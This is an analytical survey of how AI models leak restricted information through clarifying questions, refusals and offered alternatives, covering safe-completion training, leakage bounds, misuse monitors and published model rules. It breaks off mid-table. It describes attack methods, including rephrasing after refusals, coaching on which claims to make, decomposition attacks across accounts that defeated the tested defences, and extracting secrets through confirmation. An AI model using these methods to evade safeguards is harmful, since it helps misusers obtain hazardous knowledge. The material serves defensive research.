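A blank leaks nothing, by assumption. A normal reply leaks at most L on average, and the user gets one with probability t, so the expected leak is at most t times L, which is ε. If L is 1.15 and ε is 0.1, the assistant answers about 9 requests in 100. To keep the total expected leak from ten requests within 0.1, it could answer fewer than 1 in 100.

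The weak point is the assumption that a blank reveals nothing. This holds only if the assistant sends the blank regardless of what the true answer would have been. The shopkeeper's silence is informative because it depends on the guess being right. A fixed open question, asked at random, would meet the assumption as well as a blank does and might help an honest user. The assistant would still have to ignore a convenient answer to it, or the question would become a coaching leak.

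### What the limit costs honest users

The loss to honest users from random withholding is easy to calculate. If a blank reply is worth nothing to them and the assistant answers 9 per cent of requests, they get 9 per cent of the usual value. This loss applies to every request the mechanism covers, including those unrelated to anything hazardous.

A cleverer mechanism might do better, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a ceiling that applies to any mechanism that respects the limit. They assume that an honest user's benefit is the information gained about some question. Suppose a restorer wants to learn one thing about the puzzle box and a thief wants to learn how to open it. The proof has three steps:

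1. A reply can't tell the restorer more than it tells the thief, plus whatever it would tell a restorer who already knew what the thief wants to know.
2. That additional amount can't exceed the uncertainty the restorer would still have after learning the thief's answer.
3. What the reply tells the thief consists of information pointing to the right move, which the limit holds to ε, and information pointing to wrong moves.

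The restorer's benefit is therefore at most the sum of ε, the uncertainty he would still have after learning the thief's answer, and the information pointing to wrong moves. The argument works for every harmful question and every set of starting beliefs, so the lowest of the resulting upper limits applies.

If the restorer needs to open the box to mend it, he and the thief want the same answer. Once he knew it, he would have no uncertainty left, so the middle term is zero. He can get at most ε plus whatever points to wrong moves, which is little help when the correct panel is the left one. But if he only wants to know what wood the box is made of, knowing the thief's answer wouldn't help him, and the ceiling may be higher than anything he could want. The theorem proves a loss of usefulness only where useful and harmful knowledge overlap, as they do in dual-use requests.

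Where they don't overlap, an assistant can learn to reveal much less without giving up much. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that research a question using both a company's private documents and the public web. An outsider sees only the web searches and tries to infer private facts, such as how much a shop's online traffic grew in a year. The searches are questions the assistant asks, so this test resembles clarifying questions more closely than most tests of answers do.

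A small Qwen model revealed private information in 34.0 per cent of research tasks. Training it only to succeed at the tasks raised its success rate from 48.7 to 59.3 per cent, but also raised its leak rate to 51.8 per cent. Gurung and colleagues then added a penalty for searches that leaked private information on their own or added to what earlier searches had revealed. With the penalty, the leak rate fell to 6.5 per cent and the success rate was 58.1 per cent. A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found more leaks but a similar drop, from 52.0 to 14.3 per cent on a sample of 100 tasks.

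The trained model searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8 per cent of its searches instead of 42.9 per cent. It seldom needed the company's name to find a public document, so it lost almost nothing by leaving the name out. The same approach should work when a clarifying question mentions a sensitive detail unnecessarily, but it can't help much when the assistant has to ask about that detail.

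### Where the measure falls short

The formula needs a known right answer and a number for the user's belief in it. Glukhov and colleagues had both because they used 744 multiple-choice questions from a public set that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computing. Small language models played the user, and the researchers measured each model's belief by the probability it gave each option. The assistants were models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 70B. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports average leaks of 0.16 to 0.95, depending on the subject, the method and the model playing the user. A closed question that leaked 0.35 would not be negligible on that scale.

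It is doubtful that these questions represent forbidden knowledge well. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested two Claude models on biology and computing questions from the same set, and the models answered more than 99.9 per cent of them. Glukhov and colleagues had used only questions that automatic safety filters flagged, which answers part of this objection. Brown and colleagues wrote harder questions and kept 50 in biology that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent of these correctly when asked directly, but a weaker model using GPT-5's permitted replies got about half right. The general finding therefore holds for a newer model and a better test. Brown and colleagues' measure is the share of tasks a misuser completes with the strong model's help, minus the share a weak model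 completes alone. It doesn't require estimating beliefs, but it can't detect a reply that only narrows the options.

Estimating a real user's starting belief is harder, and the score depends heavily on it. The closed question that leaks 0.35 to a customer with no idea leaks only about 0.07 to one who was already 90 per cent sure of the left panel. The conversation may not show which customer is asking. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) estimates how much each of an assistant's answers adds to a conversation, but it doesn't claim to track what the user actually believes, since the user may know things the transcript doesn't show.

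The formula suits the confirmation leaks in the archive, where the user already has a guess and becomes surer of it. It works less well for naming, because the user may never have thought of the option. His starting belief is then 0, and the ratio is infinite. Replacing the 0 with a small number doesn't solve the problem. If the question raises his belief to 0.5, a starting value of 0.01 gives a leak of 1.96, while 0.001 gives 3.11, and there is no good reason to prefer either.

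A coaching leak instead reveals what to say to get an answer. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) covers this case by measuring what replies reveal about any hidden property, including whatever determines whether a model complies or refuses. In tests on seven models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. A clarifying question that explains why the assistant is asking reveals a little of that reasoning, so it probably reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, though Kaneko and Baldwin did not test this.

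Practical skill is the largest omission. Multiple-choice questions don't capture what the novice learned from the baker's question about humidity, so he might bake much better without scoring higher on a written test. A low score on the formula is therefore weak evidence that a troubleshooting question is safe.

### Tracking leakage across conversations

Enforcing a limit on total leakage requires tracking the total. This is feasible within one account and helps somewhat. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious messages and judges them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it ranked a harmful user above a harmless one 86 per cent of the time, up from 71 per cent when it judged messages singly. A determined misuser could still cause the monitor to raise many false alarms.

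Other monitors look for related requests from different accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) is designed for traffic that the service can't trace to individual users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations as they arrive and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8 per cent of attacks while wrongly blocking 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught 55 per cent at the same error rate. The advantage was larger when there was less harmless traffic.

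These monitors estimate suspicion, not leakage, so none keeps the running total of leakage that the limit requires. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also proves that no service can tell from the requests alone whether several accounts are sharing what they learn. If honest users make the same requests from new accounts indistinguishable from the attacker's, stronger protection necessarily blocks more honest users.

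Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can try again. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, requiring each to block no more than 1 per cent of honest requests for the same kind of help and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks within those limits. An attacker who learned only from which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, while one who followed a fixed plan succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time.

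A user learns very little from whether a request is allowed or blocked, but even that was enough. A clarifying question can also show the user how to improve the request, and the user can then try again from another account. Sun and colleagues suggest that services need something beyond the requests, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for opening new accounts. The probate court letter that the archive clerk asks for serves the same purpose, since a visitor can't get one by coming back under another name.

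## OpenAI's safe-completion training for dual-use requests

A limit on leakage applies to what an assistant reveals, regardless of who is asking. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with safe-completion, which judges the reply instead of the request and rewards the model for helping as much as OpenAI's safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and compares it with the refusal training OpenAI used on earlier models.

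### The same request in two wordings

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem using o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave it two requests for the same technical facts about setting off pyrotechnics. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second opens by asking the model to explain how to do it, and o3 refused in one sentence. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first as a design calculation and the second as a request for help with a dangerous device.

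The refusal contains no explanation or question, but a user who tries both wordings learns which one works. This is a coaching leak, although Yuan and colleagues don't describe it as one. Any model whose refusals depend on the wording of a request has the same weakness.

OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that someone asking about fireworks might be preparing a July 4th display, doing a school project or building explosives. Yuan and colleagues attribute o3's inconsistency to refusal training, which they say teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an answer unsafe.

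GPT-5 replied differently to the engineering version. It declined to supply the details and explained why, referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' documentation, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. It prefaced some of this advice with the condition that the user was working on a permitted, professional display.

A misuser can learn from that condition which purpose sounds acceptable. But GPT-5 withheld the details from professionals too, so a misuser would gain little by claiming to be one. The method's main advantage against coaching is that knowing which purpose to state doesn't help if the content of the answer doesn't depend on it.

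OpenAI's policy makes one exception. If a user clearly states an intent to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. A user can get around this by not stating that intent next time, but will then get only what the policy allows for everyone.

### How the training works

The method has a supervised stage, in which the model learns from examples, and a reinforcement stage, in which it learns from scores on its own replies. The supervised stage adapts deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI technique for teaching models to reason about written safety policies. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and tells it to consult the policy. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining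 examples with the policy removed from the request, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

The examples teach three kinds of reply:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers a harmless request in full.
- **Safe-completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts a subject but doesn't rule it out.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative.

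In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with a pair of earbuds. The model declines, warns about the consequences of theft and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

The three kinds of reply don't include a clarifying question. The training doesn't forbid questions, and OpenAI separately publishes rules on when its models should ask them. But a model trained only on these examples would have little training in asking.

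In the reinforcement stage, the model writes replies and two other models score them. One gives a helpfulness score, *h*, and the other a safety score, *s*, each between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A reply that severely violates the policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A minor violation gets an intermediate safety score, which reduces the reward. A safe but unhelpful reply also gets little reward. The helpfulness score gives credit for doing what the user asked and for indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative. If a full answer would violate the policy, the model can therefore get more reward by helping indirectly.

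### Can a question be unsafe?

The safety score depends on what the policy counts as harmful. OpenAI's previous policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions". The new policy counts meaningful facilitation as harmful, which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Yuan and colleagues list dimensions of facilitation including procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and ideation. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods, but not targeted or highly actionable help.

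A clarifying question can also do any of these things. A closed question that lists options can supply ideas, which makes a naming leak a form of ideation. The baker's question about the oven's humidity is troubleshooting. The clerk's question about which cabinet the visitor wants discloses that a protected file exists. A careful grader could therefore give each of these questions a low safety score. This is an inference from the policy's wording, since Yuan and colleagues don't discuss questions.

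Coaching is harder to fit into these categories. The clerk's question, "Are you settling an estate?", contains no ideas for wrongdoing, no troubleshooting and no protected data. The harm comes later, when the visitor returns with a more convincing story, so a grader that sees only the question has no reason to mark it down.

### Scoring three replies

Suppose the puzzle-box shop has an assistant that may explain the solution only to people who own a box. A customer writes, "How do I open this puzzle box?" without saying whose it is. As before, the solution is to slide the left panel. The scores below are invented to show how the reward works.

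| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed question: "Have you tried the left panel or the lid?" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| An open question: "What are you working on?" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| A general answer: "These boxes open with a few small moves in a fixed order, and the maker can send owners a new leaflet." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The general answer earns by far the highest reward. The two questions earn the same reward, although only the closed one would help a thief. If the grader missed the leak and gave the closed question a safety score of 1, its reward would rise to 0.50, higher than the open question's. A grader could easily miss the leak, because the question's wording doesn't show how the assistant chose the two moves.

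### When the benefit comes a turn later

The open question scores badly because its benefit comes in the next reply. Both of OpenAI's reward models receive only the request and the final response, so the reward for a question doesn't include whatever the user's answer later makes possible. This probably undervalues questions, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this. A generous grader could credit a question as indirect help, but the helpfulness grader's instructions in their experiments make that hard to justify. Those instructions limit grading to the last reply, on a scale from 1 for no value to 4 for a full answer, and a question that provides neither information nor an alternative doesn't clearly earn more than a 1.

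Research on ordinary questions supports the inference. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue that people who compare replies one turn at a time can't easily judge the value of a clarifying question, and may prefer a complete answer based on a guess. They simulated users who answered the model's clarifying question and then judged its next reply. Training on these two-turn judgments, rather than single-turn ones, improved the match between the models' answers and the answers users wanted by 4 to 5 per cent. The models were small and answered short factual questions.

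*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reversal. A user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that made several wrong assumptions, and the other asked what the user wanted. The code scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness. The question, which led to a correct program, scored much higher on a reward based on simulating the next few turns.

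Training on the longer view also led to some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short passages, Wu and colleagues' model correctly asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent for the model they started with. But it answered only 72 per cent of the unambiguous ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

For dual-use requests, looking ahead can also reward the assistant for asking a question and believing false answers. Suppose 80 per cent of the shop's customers own their box, and every customer claims to own one when the assistant asks. If the assistant believes them all and explains the solution, it earns 1 for each owner and 0 for everyone else, an average of 0.80. Subtracting 0.10 for the extra turn leaves 0.70, so asking now scores higher than the general answer's 0.54, even though the assistant has told one customer in five how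 to open someone else's box. This happens because an unsafe reply earns 0, the same as a useless one.

The assistant could instead ask for a receipt and give the general answer to anyone without one. That would earn an average of about 0.81 after the same deduction, which is better than taking customers at their word if the grader has accurate information about who is lying. But a grader that accepts every customer's claim would score taking them at their word at 0.90, because every solution would seem to go to an owner. A reward that looks ahead can therefore teach an assistant to ask questions that coach customers on what to claim, unless the grader has information the customer can't fake.

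Newer training methods also reward questions for the information they get from the user. The reward in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) combines the amount of information a question elicits with an estimate of its later benefits. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores each question by how well it elicits the missing fact. Neither reward penalizes a question for what it teaches the user. A trainer could multiply such a reward by a safety score, as OpenAI does, but the score would have to cover the whole conversation to detect coaching.

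### OpenAI's results

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model wrote four replies to each prompt. A reasoning model labelled the user's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious, then graded each reply for safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness averages include only safe replies.

The cleanest comparison is between two experimental OpenAI models that differed only in their safety training. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained one and slightly more helpful. On benign and malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe. The safe-completion model's largest advantage in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where it scored more than one point higher on the four-point scale.

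Much of the safe-completion model's higher helpfulness score with malicious users comes from the scoring scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a suitable alternative can score 3. Still, people with harmful aims get longer replies than before, which leaves more room for a leak. The model did slightly worse on safety for malicious prompts about illicit activity, though its unsafe replies there tended to be less severe.

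The other comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones, and it was more helpful at every level of intent. The two models also differed in design, training data and general ability, so these gains can't all be attributed to safe-completion training.

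Yuan and colleagues looked more closely at biology using 620 prompts, including harmless ones that only looked risky. The experimental safe-completion model matched the refusal-trained model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 beat o3 on both measures. Its unsafe replies were also less severe, with 14.7 per cent carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

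OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, without showing them its policy. The reviewers judged 90 per cent of the experimental safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for a matched refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the other model's 30 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. These results make it less likely that the gains come only from a grader that shares OpenAI's definitions.

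The experiments grade each reply by itself and don't report results for clarifying questions separately. They are good evidence that safe-completion training reduces harmful detail in a single reply, but they can't detect a leak that builds up over several replies.

### A test that changes only the intent

In OpenAI's sample, malicious and benign prompts may differ in subject, difficulty and technical detail as well as intent. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues tried to remove the differences other than intent in *OpenSafeIntent* (July 2026). They built 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for 805 prompts in all. A set about the puzzle box would include a request from an owner, one from a thief, and several that don't mention whose box it is.

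GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students then reviewed the sets. Uppaal and colleagues ran 20 models and sorted their replies to the dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Refusals were rare. The other results, averaged over the models, were:

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the requested topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
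| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, so the absence of instructions is poor evidence that a reply is safe. Making an answer more general could still make it safer, because models may choose general answers for the riskiest requests, which would skew the comparison. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer can leave out the steps and still reveal mechanisms, weak points or strategy. A closed question also contains no steps but may identify the weak point.

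Replies that changed the task did much better. For the puzzle box, such a reply might explain how to order a new leaflet or prove ownership to the maker. It can be specific and useful without discussing which panel moves. An assistant's clarifying questions could do the same by asking whether the customer needs a new leaflet or help proving ownership, instead of which moves the customer has tried. Uppaal and colleagues did not test this, because their categories don't include clarifying questions and each test ends after one reply.

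The problem OpenAI demonstrated with o3 has also persisted. When Uppaal and colleagues tested five wordings of each dual-use request, the models gave safe replies to all five in 53 per cent of cases and unsafe replies to all five in 21 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent, safety depended on the wording. A misuser who gets a safe reply can often get an unsafe one by rephrasing the request, even if the model never asks a clarifying question that shows how to rephrase it.

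Models were also less consistently safe when users asked for explanations or troubleshooting than when they asked for plans and procedures, where the danger is more obvious. This fits the concern about the baker's question, since a diagnostic question doesn't look like instructions either.

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score for replies that were both safe and helpful, at 0.56 out of 1, against an average of 0.42. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its training helps, but the model's other strengths could also explain the score. GPT-5.4 still gave unsafe replies. When Uppaal and colleagues showed it the prompts it had failed on and asked how a model should respond, it often recognised that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal. So a model can recognise a risky request and still include hazardous details in its reply, and it may do the same in a clarifying question.

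Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and its accuracy on dual-use replies was only moderate. In a check on 120 prompts, it rated the harm of these replies about 0.7 points lower than human annotators did on a 0-to-3 scale. If the same bias affected the main results, the true unsafe rates would be higher. However, the annotators were computer science students, and experts in the relevant fields might disagree with them.

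### How people judge partial answers

A general answer may also be attractive for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to play users with benign or malicious motives and rate replies to their requests. The researchers compared a full answer with four styles of refusal: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a related topic, and partial compliance. Partial compliance is a vague answer that covers the general subject without saying that it leaves anything out.

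People preferred full answers, followed by partial ones. On a seven-point helpfulness scale, partial answers scored 1.42 points lower than full answers, redirections 2.79 lower, refusals with reasons 3.08 lower and bare refusals 3.68 lower. Satisfaction followed a similar pattern. The motive the researchers assigned made very little difference overall, but refusals annoyed people playing malicious users more than those playing benign ones.

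These results are a weak argument for partial answers to hazardous requests. Most of the 20 requests appeared harmless, such as how vaccines work or which jokes have stood the test of time, so a bare refusal would irritate almost anyone. The researchers also checked that none of the replies contained harmful content, so the study can't show which style of reply leaks most.

Designers should also be cautious about partial answers, which scored slightly better on transparency than refusals that gave reasons, even though only the partial answers concealed that something was missing. People can't easily notice what a reply leaves out, so an honest user may mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Safe-completion doesn't require this concealment. For example, GPT-5's reply about pyrotechnics said what it would not provide.

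The study also found that reward models' scores didn't match people's preferences. Zheng and colleagues scored the same styles with six reward models of the kind that developers use in training, and these often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. The nine language models they tested seldom used it. All of these models are now old, and OpenAI's reward explicitly gives credit for limited help. But the result shows that a reward model can systematically underrate a style of reply that users like. The same may happen to clarifying questions, which the study didn't test.

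### Can an alternative give away the answer?

Safe-completion training rewards a model for offering an alternative when it can't fulfil a request. That alternative can leak the withheld answer if the model uses the answer to choose it. Suppose the shop's assistant declines to explain the puzzle box but adds, "I can tell you how to wax the left panel so it slides smoothly." The advice about wax is harmless, but the customer now knows which panel to slide. An offer to order a replacement leaflet reveals nothing, because the assistant could make the same offer for any box.

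The best available measurement comes from *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small models on 1,345 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the replies that offered an alternative or an explanation, and found detail that could help the user do harm in 8.6 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 and 6.1 per cent of those from Qwen2.5.

Kwon and colleagues then adjusted Llama's internal activity as it wrote, so that it offered alternatives more often. They found the adjustment by comparing the activity behind refusals that explained themselves with the activity behind short ones. When they pushed only towards alternatives, the share of replies offering an alternative that also contained harmful detail rose to 24.9 per cent. It was 18.0 per cent when they pushed towards refusal at the start of each reply and towards alternatives later. This combined method raised safe alternatives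 from 22 to 61 per cent of all replies, but it also raised replies with both an alternative and harmful detail from about 2 to 13 per cent.

The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98 per cent of a sample of 200 replies, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini flagged about twice as many replies. Both judges assessed the whole reply, so the harmful detail may have been outside the suggested alternative. The experiment changed the models' activity directly instead of training them with a safety reward, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's method has the same effect. It does suggest that pushing a model to be constructive, without an equally strong push for safety, makes leaks more likely.

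*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used GPT-4o to examine replies to 520 harmful requests under four conditions. None of the replies that GPT-4o classified as refusals contained actionable harmful content at the study's main threshold. However, GPT-4o both classified the replies and rated how specific their content was. It may have classified some replies as non-refusals because they contained harmful detail, which would have excluded them from the count.

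Neither study's judges would flag the offer to wax the left panel, because they looked for harmful information in the text and the offer mentions only furniture care. To detect the leak, an evaluator would have to compare the alternatives a model offers when different answers are correct, or apply Glukhov and colleagues' measure to them. Either method would work for clarifying questions and for the unrequested offers that assistants add to the end of their answers.

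## Telling a model to ask first: published rules and a 13-model test

In safe-completion training, a model learns from its scores whether a question is worth asking. A developer can also tell the model directly when to ask, either in a general statement of how it should behave or in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general statements, which differ on whether a model should ask what a request is for.

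### OpenAI's rule against asking about intent

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It gives each rule a level of authority, and developers and users cannot override rules at the highest level, "root". One root rule covers requests whose purpose is unclear. If no other rule forbids the answer, the model should typically assume good intentions and help. It must never decide whether to refuse by asking users what they intend.

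In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without suggesting any plan to build one. The approved reply gives the standard formula for a sphere's volume and adds a short caution. Refusing counts as a violation, and so does asking whether the user intends to build the bomb. But if the user first asks for help building it, the model should refuse the same calculation.

OpenAI gives no reason for the ban at that point, but its comment on another rule suggests one. Under that rule, models may not write political persuasion tailored to a particular person, even if the user claims to be that person and asks to have their own mind changed. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate, which is the coaching problem applied to a claim of identity.

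A rough calculation shows how little an unverified answer helps. Suppose 1,000 people ask the puzzle-box shop's assistant how to open a box, and 50 of them are thieves. The assistant asks each one, "Is it yours?" If 98 per cent of the owners and 90 per cent of the thieves say yes, it will help 931 owners and 45 thieves. Thieves make up 5 per cent of the people who asked and 4.6 per cent of the people it helps. It will also turn away 19 owners, who perhaps misread the question, and five thieves, who now know to say yes.

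A model can safely skip the clarifying question only if its answer is safe for everyone, so OpenAI separately limits what the answer may contain. On subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses, a model may give neutral facts but no step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that would increase the danger. The limit applies even if the user has a historical or educational purpose, so asking about that purpose wouldn't change what the model may say.

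A model may still ask about a user's purpose when no answer would get the user restricted information. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a mayor's personal phone number. The model declines, then invites the user to explain why they want to get in touch so that it can suggest an official channel. A user who invents a reason learns only how to contact the mayor's office, which is public information.

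The ban doesn't remove coaching altogether, because the stated purpose can still change the answer. OpenAI's models should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A thief who gets a refusal can try again, claiming to be a shopkeeper, even if the model hasn't asked a question. OpenAI admits that a thief could use the answer meant for shopkeepers, and treats this as misuse by a person, which it can punish by acting against the account.

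OpenAI's guidance on ordinary clarifying questions is much more permissive. The model should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model may ask a closed question naming three teams. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should answer for the city in New York and invite a correction. The downsides OpenAI lists include the user's time, computing expense and actions that can't be undone, but not what the user might learn from the question.

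OpenAI does treat some questions as harmful, though. When a user says they want to shoot someone, asking whether they already have a gun or would like advice on getting one counts as a violation. Both options in this closed question move the user closer to the harm.

### What OpenAI says about refusals that reveal

OpenAI does consider leaks when the reply is a refusal. Suppose a model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions contain that word. OpenAI says the model should refuse, which reveals nothing because it would also have refused if the word weren't there. If the user then asks whether the model recognises the opening words of the instruction, a refusal would confirm the guess, since the model wouldn't have refused a wrong one. OpenAI warns that a determined user could reconstruct a whole secret this way, one word at a time.

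The approved reply to the second question is partly a clarifying question. The model says the words could be the start of a phrase and asks for more context. Because the model already knows the phrase, OpenAI calls this reply a lie of omission. OpenAI would rather the model refuse than lie, but it prefers even an outright lie to revealing confidential information.

The same reasoning applies to hazardous knowledge. In a redacted example, a user describes a mixture and asks whether the model knows of any use for it, hoping to confirm a guess about a chemical weapon. OpenAI wants the model to reply as if it didn't know, because refusing would confirm the guess.

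As with a Glomar response, right and wrong guesses get the same reply, but OpenAI's model pretends not to recognize the right one instead of refusing both. A clarifying question hides that recognition only if the model asks it just as readily about phrases it has never seen. If the model usually dismisses meaningless phrases and asks for context only about the secret one, asking for context confirms the guess. The model also has to keep up the pretence. In the chemical example, it offers to guess what happens at each step, and those guesses would have to be no better than its guesses about a useless mixture.

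OpenAI also notes that a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information can itself contain that information, which is one reason for keeping some policies confidential. A clarifying question that explains exactly which policy limit a request is close to could leak hazardous information in the same way.

These rules date from 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly concern teenagers. The August update also clarified how to handle false premises and added a section on capabilities and limits. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on intent or clarification. Current models may not fully follow the rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models, and training can produce behaviour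 that conflicts with it.

### Anthropic's approach to unverified reasons

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives a user's reasons more weight. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message, then choosing the response that would be best for the whole group. It says some help is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. Other help is acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with it.

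Context and stated reasons can shift the decision either way. Claude might tell a user more about medication if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around its limits. So it can be worth asking about purpose, and Anthropic approves, in the Sonnet 5 system card, of a model that asks what an artifact is for before making it. OpenAI's rule would forbid a model from asking that question in order to decide whether to refuse.

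The two companies agree more closely on the most harmful content, which both withhold whatever the user says. They differ on the many requests of intermediate risk, where Anthropic's approach can help a professional more but also lets a misuser gain more by lying convincingly.

Neither company's guidance on asking clarifying questions addresses what the question itself reveals, but Anthropic's exercise could easily cover this. Of the 1,000 people who ask about the puzzle box, a question about the left panel would usefully remind the 950 owners of something they were entitled to know, but it would show the 50 thieves where to push. Claude could weigh these effects as it weighs the effects of an answer. An open question about what went wrong with the leaflet would help most of the owners and none of the thieves.

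### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Published rules show what a company wants its models to do. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth tested what happens when a system prompt tells a model to ask a clarifying question. They kept the users' requests fixed and changed only the system prompt, so any difference in a model's replies came from that prompt.

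The test used eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing harmful requests, clarifying unclear ones, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, distrusting instructions inside quoted text, giving limited safe help, or analysing harmful text without acting on it. Each kind came in three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, as in "Be careful with unclear requests." An explicit prompt gave conditions for applying it. The third level added a fallback for doubtful cases. With three wordings of each kind at each level, there were 72 prompts, plus a condition with no system prompt.

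The requests came from three public test sets. HarmBench supplied 400 harmful requests, and XSTest supplied 450, some unsafe and some that only sound unsafe. The other 2,520 came from IHEval, which tests how models handle conflicting instructions. Ten models with downloadable weights, from small Llama and Qwen models to Gemma 4, received the full set. Because of the cost, three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 50 requests each under every prompt. The analysis covers 2,420,427 valid responses.

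A small Llama model sorted the responses into six kinds: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help, deference to higher-ranking instructions, and treating outside text as data. It received only the response, without the request or the system prompt, so that the prompt's instructions couldn't directly influence its label.

### Discriminability and criterion

A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise. Here the signal is an unsafe request, so refusing one is a hit and refusing a safe request is a false alarm.

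Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests it refuses. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well its refusals separate the two groups:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Criterion, written c, measures how ready the model is to refuse, with lower values meaning readier:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. A model that refuses 84 per cent of unsafe requests and 16 per cent of safe ones therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. Two invented changes to its system prompt show the difference between the measures:

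| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
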